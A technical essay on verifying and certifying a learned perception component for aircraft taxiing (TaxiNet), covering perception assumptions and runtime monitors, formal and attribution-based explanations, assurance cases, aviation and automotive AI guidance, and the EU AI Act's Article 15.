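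Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive a more precise requirement for taxiing. They model only the controller and the aircraft, leaving out the camera and network. After checking that this part is safe with perfect perception, they work backwards from the unsafe states and remove every state from which perception can no longer prevent an accident. The sequences of estimates that remain form the weakest assumption, which a perception system satisfies exactly when the complete system is safe in the model.

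For a controller that always moves one position towards the side where it believes the centreline lies, with a disturbance of up to 1, the weakest assumption is:

| True position | Estimates that keep the aircraft safe |
|---|---|
| 2 | Right of the line |
| 1 | Right of the line or on it |
| 0 | Any |
| −1 | Left of the line or on it |
| −2 | Left of the line |

Estimating 2 at position 0 is harmless, but estimating 0 at position 2 could be disastrous, even though both estimates are off by two positions. Developers can use the table to choose test images and to give dangerous errors more weight in training.

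Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy such an assumption. They propose monitoring the assumption instead, but the monitor may not have access to the aircraft's true position. Without it, the monitor must reject any sequence of estimates that could lead to an accident from some possible position. This is far too strict on the five-position taxiway. Even if the aircraft starts at a known position, it could be at either edge after two steps, and the monitor would have to reject the third estimate whatever its value. In practice, engineers need a more predictable environment or an independent position sensor. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use the network's measured errors to calculate how often a monitor would intervene.

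*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses conformal prediction in place of a fixed error limit. The shield permits only actions that are safe for every position in the predicted set. If the set is {0, 1, 2}, the taxiway shield permits only −1. If the set contains both edges, no action is safe, and the system needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the camera.

With these methods, engineers state assumptions about wind and perception that they can measure, instead of leaving the risk of a wrong model unspecified. The model can still be wrong in conditions outside those assumptions, such as when ice prevents the aircraft from turning at the assumed rate. The catalogue entry for a synthesised controller should therefore list the assumptions beside the property, with the evidence for each and the action to take when a monitor detects a violation.

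## Explainability as a property to check

Explainability depends on the people involved, whereas an assessor can check whether a shield keeps the aircraft on the taxiway without knowing who will operate the aircraft. The ISO/IEC draft of 42119-3 defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The wording comes from specification 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

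The same network with the same explanations can be explainable to one person and not to another. Suppose TaxiNet highlights the pixels that most affected its position estimate. A developer with an afternoon to study the picture might learn that the network relies on a shadow, but a pilot with four seconds before the aircraft crosses the taxiway edge will probably learn nothing useful from it. A catalogue entry for explainability therefore has to name the audience and what they need to do with the explanation.

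Specification 6254 adds that an explanation for end users can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may be sensible for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but it would be dangerous for a pilot deciding whether to trust an estimate, because a simple but inaccurate explanation could hide a fault.

### Checkable parts of explainability

Explainability as a whole has no formula, but several parts of it can be stated precisely enough to check.

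| Part | Question | Technique | Example for TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the explanation match what the model computes? | Statistical evaluation | Alter the highest-scoring pixels and compare the effect on the estimate with that of altering random pixels |
| Stability | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Testing | Search for two nearly identical images with very different explanations |
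| Sufficiency | Do the named features fix the output? | Formal verification | Prove that changes to all the other pixels cannot move the estimate by more than a set limit |
| Usefulness | Does the audience do its task better? | User study | Measure how many wrong estimates pilots notice with and without explanations |

Stability can conflict with fidelity. If a tiny change to an image makes the network switch from following the centreline to following a shadow, a faithful explanation has to change too. Developers should therefore require stable explanations only where the network behaves stably.

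The draft of 42119-3 lists explanation methods such as SHAP, LIME and saliency maps as examples of evaluation, alongside explainability testing with users. But SHAP and LIME produce explanations, so running them doesn't show that the explanations are faithful or useful. The draft's annex on explainability covers the qualitative evaluation of classification models. TaxiNet's network falls outside that scope because it outputs numbers rather than classes.

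### How SHAP produces its scores

Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) bases its scores on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players.

Consider a simple classifier that decides whether an aircraft should stop. It has three yes-or-no inputs: the camera is blocked, the aircraft is near the edge, and the aircraft points outwards. The rule is

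stop = blocked or (edge and outwards)

In the case being explained, all three inputs are true and the output is "stop". The calculation starts from a baseline, here with all three inputs false and the output "go". It then sets the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records which of them changes the output. The result depends on the order, so the calculation covers all six orders.

| Order | Input that changes the output to "stop" |
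|---|---|
| Blocked, edge, outwards | Blocked |
| Blocked, outwards, edge | Blocked |
| Edge, blocked, outwards | Blocked |
| Edge, outwards, blocked | Outwards |
| Outwards, blocked, edge | Blocked |
| Outwards, edge, blocked | Edge |

"Blocked" changes the output in four of the six orders, so its score is 4/6, and the other two inputs get 1/6 each. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output ("stop", counted as 1) and the baseline output (0).

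The scores depend on the baseline. If the camera is blocked in the baseline too, the output is "stop" from the beginning and all three scores are zero. SHAP usually averages over many baseline examples from a data set, so a different data set can change the scores. TaxiNet's 216,000 input values have 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so a tool has to approximate the scores by sampling subsets or grouping pixels into larger regions.

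Even when the scores are exact, two reasonable tests of fidelity can give opposite results. One test removes the highest-scoring feature and checks whether the output changes. Here, setting "blocked" to false leaves the output at "stop", because the aircraft is still near the edge and pointing outwards, so the explanation fails. Another test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scoring feature. This changes the output from "go" to "stop", so the explanation passes. Developers should choose the test before they see the results, based on how people will use the scores.

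### How a formal explanation guarantees the output

A formal explanation is a set of features that is enough to guarantee the output. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, define it for a network *f* and an input *x*. If *A* is the set of features in the explanation, then for every input *x*′ that agrees with *x* on *A* and differs by at most ε in any other feature,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ δ

For a classifier, δ is 0, meaning the class stays the same. This is local robustness with some inputs held fixed, so the tools described under formal verification can check it.

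The procedure tests one feature at a time. It lets that feature vary together with all those it has already left out, and asks the verifier whether the output can change. If not, it leaves the feature out as well. For the stopping rule, with each input free to be true or false, it works as follows:

| Feature tested | Features that may vary | Can the output change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Blocked | No | Leave out |
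| Edge | Blocked, edge | Yes, if both are false | Keep |
| Outwards | Blocked, outwards | Yes, if both are false | Keep |

The explanation is {edge, outwards}. It is minimal, because dropping either feature would break the guarantee, but it is not the smallest possible. Testing "edge" and "outwards" first would leave both out and give the explanation {blocked}. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-feature example with the same structure to distinguish a "minimal" explanation from a "minimum" one, which is the smallest possible. Finding a minimum often takes too much computation for large networks, so tools usually find a minimal set and test the features in an order that tends to make it small.

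Testing each feature separately and leaving out all those that pass would be wrong. In this example, no single input can change the output on its own, so all three would be left out. The explanation would be empty, even though the output can change when all three inputs vary.

The example also shows how attribution scores differ from guarantees. "Edge" and "outwards" have a combined SHAP score of only 1/3, yet together they fully determine the output. Specification 6254 similarly distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which is sufficient for the decision whether or not the system used it. A program that checks the camera first and stops there would never read the other two inputs. {Edge, outwards} would still be a justification for its output, but not the rationale.

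### What the guarantee depends on

Definitions differ in how far the remaining features may vary. *Slice and Explain* (2026) lets them take any value in their permitted ranges, whereas *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) limits them to a set distance ε from the original input, as Wu and colleagues do. With such a limit, an explanation may be short simply because ε is small. For one handwritten zero, Wu and colleagues found that no change of up to 1% per pixel could alter the classification, so every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty. The guarantee is as strong as it can be for that limit, but the explanation doesn't tell a user why the network classified the image as a zero.

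If the verifier is sound, the explanation is sufficient. When an incomplete verifier gives no answer, the procedure has to keep the feature in question, which makes the explanation larger. On handwritten digits, replacing a complete verifier with a faster incomplete one increased the average explanation from 181 to 331 pixels and reduced the time from 175 to 106 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method, with ε set to 5%, to a small version of TaxiNet that estimates cross-track position from greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels. The explanations marked the centreline and a more distant line, which is reassuring. They also marked an area at the bottom middle of some images where there was no line. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to detect the absence of the centreline there as well as its presence elsewhere. The estimate was within about 0.2 metres of the true position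 in all six published examples, so these examples don't show what the network relies on when it is badly wrong.

The explanations do not support their conclusion that modest changes, such as a change in brightness with the weather, would not compromise taxiing. The guarantee covers only images in which the marked pixels keep their exact values, and a change in brightness alters those pixels too. Unless the verifier ran out of time, each pixel was marked because changing it and the unmarked pixels by up to 5% can move the estimate by more than the permitted δ. The developer should verify the brightness property directly.

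### Experiments on fidelity and sufficiency

Anchors, a widely used method without formal guarantees, divides an image into segments and selects those that seem sufficient for the classification. Wu and colleagues tested whether the selected segments were sufficient on 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs. They kept these segments, replaced the rest of each picture with other images from the same data set, and checked whether the classification changed.

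| Number of replacements tried | Digit explanations that held | Traffic-sign explanations that held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

More than a quarter of the traffic-sign explanations failed within ten replacements. Others survived all 1,000, so explanation quality varies a lot between images, which an average would hide. In one case, the model classified a "keep right" sign with a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

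VeriX scores 100% in the same comparison, but for a different kind of change. Its guarantee covers changes of up to 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, which are far smaller than replacing the whole background. The experiment is good evidence that Anchors explanations aren't sufficient, but it doesn't show how VeriX explanations would do if the background were replaced.

VeriX also takes longer to provide its guarantee, averaging 175 seconds per digit and 854 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 13 and 26 seconds for Anchors. FAME reduces the time by leaving out many features at once. It computes a linear bound on how much each feature could reduce the winning class's lead, and leaves out a group only if the combined reduction is smaller than the lead. For example, if the lead is 1.0 and three pixels could reduce it by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, FAME can leave out any two of them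 but not all three.

The table compares this with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, on fully connected and convolutional networks. The figures are averages over images for which a permitted change could alter the classification.

| Task and network | VeriX+: features | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: features | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
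| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster every time. Boumazouza and colleagues also describe its explanations as consistently smaller, but those for the fully connected traffic-sign network were larger. They believe they are the first to produce formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on small colour photographs. Formal explanations are evidently becoming practical for larger networks, though these are still much smaller than the networks in most current vision systems.

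### Whether explanations help people

Both teams compare explanations by size, and Boumazouza and colleagues call a smaller one strictly better as long as it is sufficient. Comparing size makes sense for evaluating algorithms, but a person may find 150 scattered pixels harder to interpret than a connected area of 300. Only an experiment with the intended audience can show which is more useful.

For TaxiNet, such an experiment could ask pilots to flag position estimates that are more than 3 metres wrong. One group sees only the image and the estimate, and another also sees the explanation. A third group sees an explanation that belongs to a different image, to test whether the content matters or any coloured overlay has the same effect. The figures below are invented and assume that half of the estimates are wrong.

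| Group | Wrong estimates flagged | Correct estimates flagged | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| Explanation | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Explanation of another image | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The explanations have only made the pilots more suspicious, and an irrelevant explanation has the same effect. Reporting only the first column of results would therefore wrongly suggest a clear benefit. If only 1% of estimates are wrong in operation, explanations reduce the share of correct judgements from about 90% to 70%. The study needs about 90 people per group, if each judges one wrong estimate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

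Explanations can also make people less suspicious. The annex on limitations in ISO/IEC's draft specification *ISO IEC DTS 6254* includes confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. A study that measures only whether participants trust the system more would count persuasion as success.

Another test measures simulatability, the term used in specification 6254 for people's ability to work out the output themselves from the information provided. Participants see an explanation and predict the model's output for a new input. The test suits the three-feature stopping rule well but a heat map poorly, because a pilot who knows which pixels mattered still doesn't know how the network converts them into metres.

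### Requirement or means of checking

Some people regard explainability as a requirement in its own right. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. Certification happens before deployment, while an explanation may be needed at any time afterwards, especially when investigators are trying to understand unexpected behaviour. Some users also need explanations to do their work. Specification 6254 gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to overrule an automated diagnosis because it is atypical. The doctor cannot tell from a low error rate whether this particular diagnosis is wrong. Laws can also require explanations, whether or not the explanations improve safety.

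The opposing view is that explanations are a means of checking other properties and add no assurance by themselves. A network's estimate can be 4 metres off and still have a faithful, stable and sufficient explanation. VeriX explains wrong answers the same way it explains correct ones. On this view, a developer who finds that TaxiNet relies on a shadow has a good reason to run more tests, but the assurance comes from the tests. The [simulation study](#) in X-Plane supports this, since the team confirmed the shadow's effect by switching shadows off.

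Checking a property directly can also be more conclusive than reading explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that a formal explanation could reveal bias in a skin-disease classifier by including the patient's skin tone. If the explanation leaves out skin tone, changing skin tone within the permitted range cannot alter that patient's diagnosis, but the classifier may still be fair if the explanation includes it. In the stopping example, {blocked} is a valid explanation, yet changing "blocked" alone has no effect. A direct check of individual fairness changes only the skin tone, so it would be conclusive in both cases.

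Specification 6254 covers both roles, with separate clauses on evaluating the explainability component and on what explainability contributes to evaluation. Which role applies depends mainly on whether someone has to act on the explanation. Nobody reads a heat map while TaxiNet steers automatically, so in normal operation its explanations are a debugging aid, and the safety case should rest on the properties they help to test. If a pilot has to decide whether to accept each estimate, the explanation's usefulness to the pilot becomes a system requirement and has to be checked with a user study. For accident investigators, a checkable requirement is that the system stores the images, the estimates and the exact version of the network, so that they can reproduce the output and compute explanations later.

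## Property catalogues in certification and law

A stored image, a proof or a set of simulated runs becomes evidence only when someone connects it to a claim about the aircraft. Developers usually do this in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Each link in the argument consists of a claim, a property that supports it, the result of checking that property, and the reasons the result is sufficient. A catalogue provides the property and suggests how to check it, but the developer has to supply the claim, the result and the reasons.

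### One link of the case for TaxiNet

The made-up link below uses the 3-metre limit on lasting errors from earlier sections.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the component makes no lasting error of more than 3 metres in its position estimate |
| Property | In fewer than 1 taxi run in 1,000, the average signed error over any 5 seconds exceeds 3 metres to either side |
| Result | 2,995 independent runs without a violation, which supports the property with 95% confidence |
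| Reasons | An error of 3 metres leaves 5 of the 8 metres to the edge for gusts and the aircraft's width; simulation shows that errors within this limit don't take the aircraft off the taxiway; the runs follow the pattern of use; the tested network is the installed one |

The property is weaker than the claim because it allows a lasting error in up to one run in 1,000. Something else, such as a pilot who can take over, has to handle those runs, and another link must show that this works.

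The reasons are easier to challenge than the result. If the team did all 2,995 runs in the morning, the link fails even though the result is still correct. The link also fails if the team tested the network on a desktop computer and then converted it for the aircraft without checking the effect of the conversion.

Published guidance helps least with these reasons. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about operation into evidence about a learned component. EASA does provide a worked example, Daedalean's visual landing system, whose requirements limit the distribution of absolute errors over sequences of frames. These requirements account for time, as the property above does, but a requirement for taxiing needs signed errors to catch a steady error to one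 side.

### What aviation and automotive documents require

EASA's March 2024 concept paper comes closest to a property catalogue. It consists of numbered objectives, each with suggestions for meeting it. The table lists the main objectives on model properties, with examples adapted to TaxiNet.

| Objective | What the developer verifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LM-09 | Performance on test data | Average error on images not used in training |
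| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Retraining with some images replaced or mislabelled gives a similar network |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model across the ODD | Sensor noise barely moves the estimate at any permitted hour |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions | Fog, snow, images from outside the ODD and adversarial images |
| LM-14 | Validity of the predicted generalisation bounds | The test error stays below a limit stated in advance |
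| LM-16 | Completeness of the verification | Tests of performance cover every pair of ODD conditions |
| IMP-06 | Preservation of properties after conversion | The installed network still meets its error limits |

The 20-run plan for surfaces, weather and light would cover every pair of these conditions. Stability is more demanding, because the developer has to cover the whole ODD. For robustness, EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. This limit still largely applies to neural networks that process camera images, although tools can now prove some global properties of small networks.

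The objectives also specify what to repeat after a change. If an airline wants to use an approved TaxiNet at another airport, the developer needs data for the new conditions and has to verify the network again. If only the onboard computer changes, most of the repeated work concerns the implementation. Developers who improve the network after a failed test may also have to collect a new test set, because the old one may no longer be valid.

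EASA's 2024 paper includes an automatic taxiing system by Boeing that is separate from TaxiNet. This system receives its taxi clearance by radio, plans a route and detects obstacles with a lidar, while the flight crew monitors it and can override it. EASA's AI levels depend on the human's role. A system that acts automatically under human oversight is Level 2, and one with little or no human intervention is Level 3, which the 2024 paper does not cover. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and accepted comments until 12 August.

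The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to EASA's paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it initially limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't permit learning during operation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations of each aviation domain, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). The September paper does not mention a second proposal among EASA's recent publications.

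Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator, the FAA, describes a first issue limited to level C and to models that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stay fixed. Aviation's scale of development assurance runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and level C corresponds to "major" failures. If the hazard assessment for a taxiing system found that a wrong position estimate could have consequences worse than major, the developers couldn't use the standard unless they changed the design, for example by adding an independent safeguard.

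The standard is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. The presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the use cases are not due until June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the objectives without worked examples.

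NASA's recommendations to the FAA have a similar technical scope. Agogino and colleagues want developers to show that the model achieves the required performance during development, after development, and after conversion into executable form.

For road vehicles, the counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system overlooking a pedestrian in low sun. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data sets, verify it and assemble an assurance argument. The method is similar to AMLAS, and in both, the developer sets the acceptance limits.

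| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; consultation closed |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not yet law |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft |
| NASA recommendations | Published in May 2024; advice to the regulator |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard |

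### Preserving a property after conversion

Developers usually verify a network in the software they used to train it and then convert it for the aircraft's computer. Conversion can change the number format and the order of calculations, so the two versions can give slightly different estimates. Developers can repeat the entire verification on the installed version, or they can reproduce the training software's calculations exactly, which takes a lot of work and has to be redone whenever that software changes.

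Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a cheaper method for ED-324. Let *f* be the true value, *f*₁ the trained network and *f*₂ the installed one. The developer measures ε, the largest difference between *f*₁ and *f*₂ on the test data. For each test image,

|*f*₂ − *f*| ≤ |*f*₂ − *f*₁| + |*f*₁ − *f*|

so the largest error can rise by at most ε. The same holds for the bias (the average signed error, without its sign) and the mean absolute error. If conversion moves no estimate by more than 0.05 metres, the results for TaxiNet might be:

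| Metric | Limit | Trained network | Installed network, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 3.00 m | 2.80 m | 2.85 m |
| Bias | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | 0.35 m |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 m | 0.70 m | 0.75 m |

The trained network therefore has to beat each limit by a margin that covers the conversion.

Two of the printed formulas need correcting before use. The formula for bias gives the permitted conversion error as the limit minus the largest error. Here that is 0.50 − 2.80 metres, which is negative, so no conversion would be permitted. The paper's derivation leads instead to the limit minus the bias, which is 0.20 metres.

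The mistake in the formula for the mean squared error is more serious, because it makes the margin too small. The printed allowance is ε² + 2ε|bias|. Suppose a network's errors on two images are +1 and −1 metre, so its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If conversion moves each estimate 0.1 metres further from the truth, the mean squared error rises by 0.21 to 1.21, but the printed allowance, with ε = 0.1, is only 0.01. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error gives 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.21, which is correct.

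For a classifier, each class's score can change by at most ε. The answer can change only if the winning class leads by 2ε or less, so the developer can count the correct test answers with a lead that small and subtract their share of the test set from the accuracy.

Valot and colleagues define four levels at which a developer can specify the network for conversion. SL0 contains only mathematical formulas. SL1 adds the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it. SL2 fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, because rounding can make (*a* + *b*) + *c* differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). SL3 adds the hardware that performs each operation, where the outputs should match exactly. A higher level makes ε smaller but takes more work. In the team's industrial case studies, converted networks could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers or on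 an embedded computer.

The method works for scores on a data set. Other entries in a catalogue need more care:

- Local robustness survives with a weaker limit. If a proof limits the trained network's change to δ, the installed network's change is at most δ + 2ε. But here ε must hold for every image in the neighbourhood, which measurements on test images don't establish.
- Monotonicity may not survive at all. If the trained network estimates 1.400 metres for one position and 1.401 for the next one to the right, a conversion error of 0.01 metres can reverse their order.

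A developer who needs these properties should prove them for the installed version, or prove that both versions give identical outputs for every permitted input.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act turns some of the qualities in a catalogue into legal duties. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

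For accuracy, the provider must declare in the instructions for use the metrics and the levels achieved. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment, and the provider may use back-up systems for this. A system that keeps learning also needs protection against feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs become its training data. For cybersecurity, security measures must address attacks such as manipulated training data, altered models and adversarial examples.

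A single catalogue entry called "robustness" is not enough. A proof of local robustness, for example, does not rule out a backdoor or show what the system does when the camera fails.

Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly. Aviation has its own safety law, and Article 108 of the AI Act requires future aviation rules to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A developer of TaxiNet would therefore have to satisfy EASA's rules rather than Article 15 itself. The Act treats road vehicles in a similar way.

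Where the article applies directly, harmonised European standards are supposed to give "appropriate" a technical meaning. A provider that follows such a standard has a legal presumption of conformity, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been drafting prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. International documents such as ISO/IEC 42119-3 and 25059 do not create this presumption by themselves.

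The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until the standards are final, providers have to decide for themselves which metrics and levels are appropriate.

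### How much evidence is enough

The aviation documents raise the same difficulty. Agogino and colleagues name relevant and necessary kinds of evidence, but leave to later work how much is enough and how to determine a component's criticality. EASA expects the developer to set the acceptable levels of robustness and stability. The conference paper adds that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, which is sensible but gives no criterion for when to stop testing.

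Supporters of fixed thresholds can cite the SAE and EUROCAE presentation's claim that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A threshold lets developers plan their tests and lets assessors treat competitors alike. It also makes unwelcome results harder to explain away. If two of TaxiNet's 2,995 runs violated the property, the network would fail under a fixed plan. A team that only had to make a persuasive argument could blame one violation on an unusual shadow, remove that hour from the ODD, and dismiss the other as a labelling error. Each step might be reasonable, but the team would probably not have looked for reasons to exclude two successful runs.

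Supporters of argument-based judgement reply that a general threshold can't reflect the system around the component. An error of 3 metres may be tolerable on one taxiway and disastrous on a narrower one. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 runs may be acceptable if an independent monitor stops the aircraft, but not if nothing does. A developer can also meet a threshold with the wrong metric, since two networks with the same average error can steer an aircraft very differently.

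Some thresholds are also too strict to check by testing. Conventional guidance for large aeroplanes allows about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a team would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous taxiing with one aircraft.

Conventional aviation certification avoids this problem for software by specifying the work to be done instead of a failure rate to be measured. DO-178C lists objectives for each level of criticality, and ED-324 will also adjust its objectives to the effect on safety. A fixed list makes approval more predictable, but completing it is weaker evidence for a neural network, because the network's parameters don't trace back to requirements. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody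 can understand or track their decision-making. A strict reading of that position would exclude TaxiNet's network whatever its test results.

Argument is easier to justify where a limit depends on the particular system, as TaxiNet's 3-metre limit does. But regulators could fix the confidence level for each level of criticality, require developers to register the test plan and the operational design domain (ODD) before testing, and count every run. EASA already sets one such general minimum by specifying that performance tests cover all pairs of ODD conditions.
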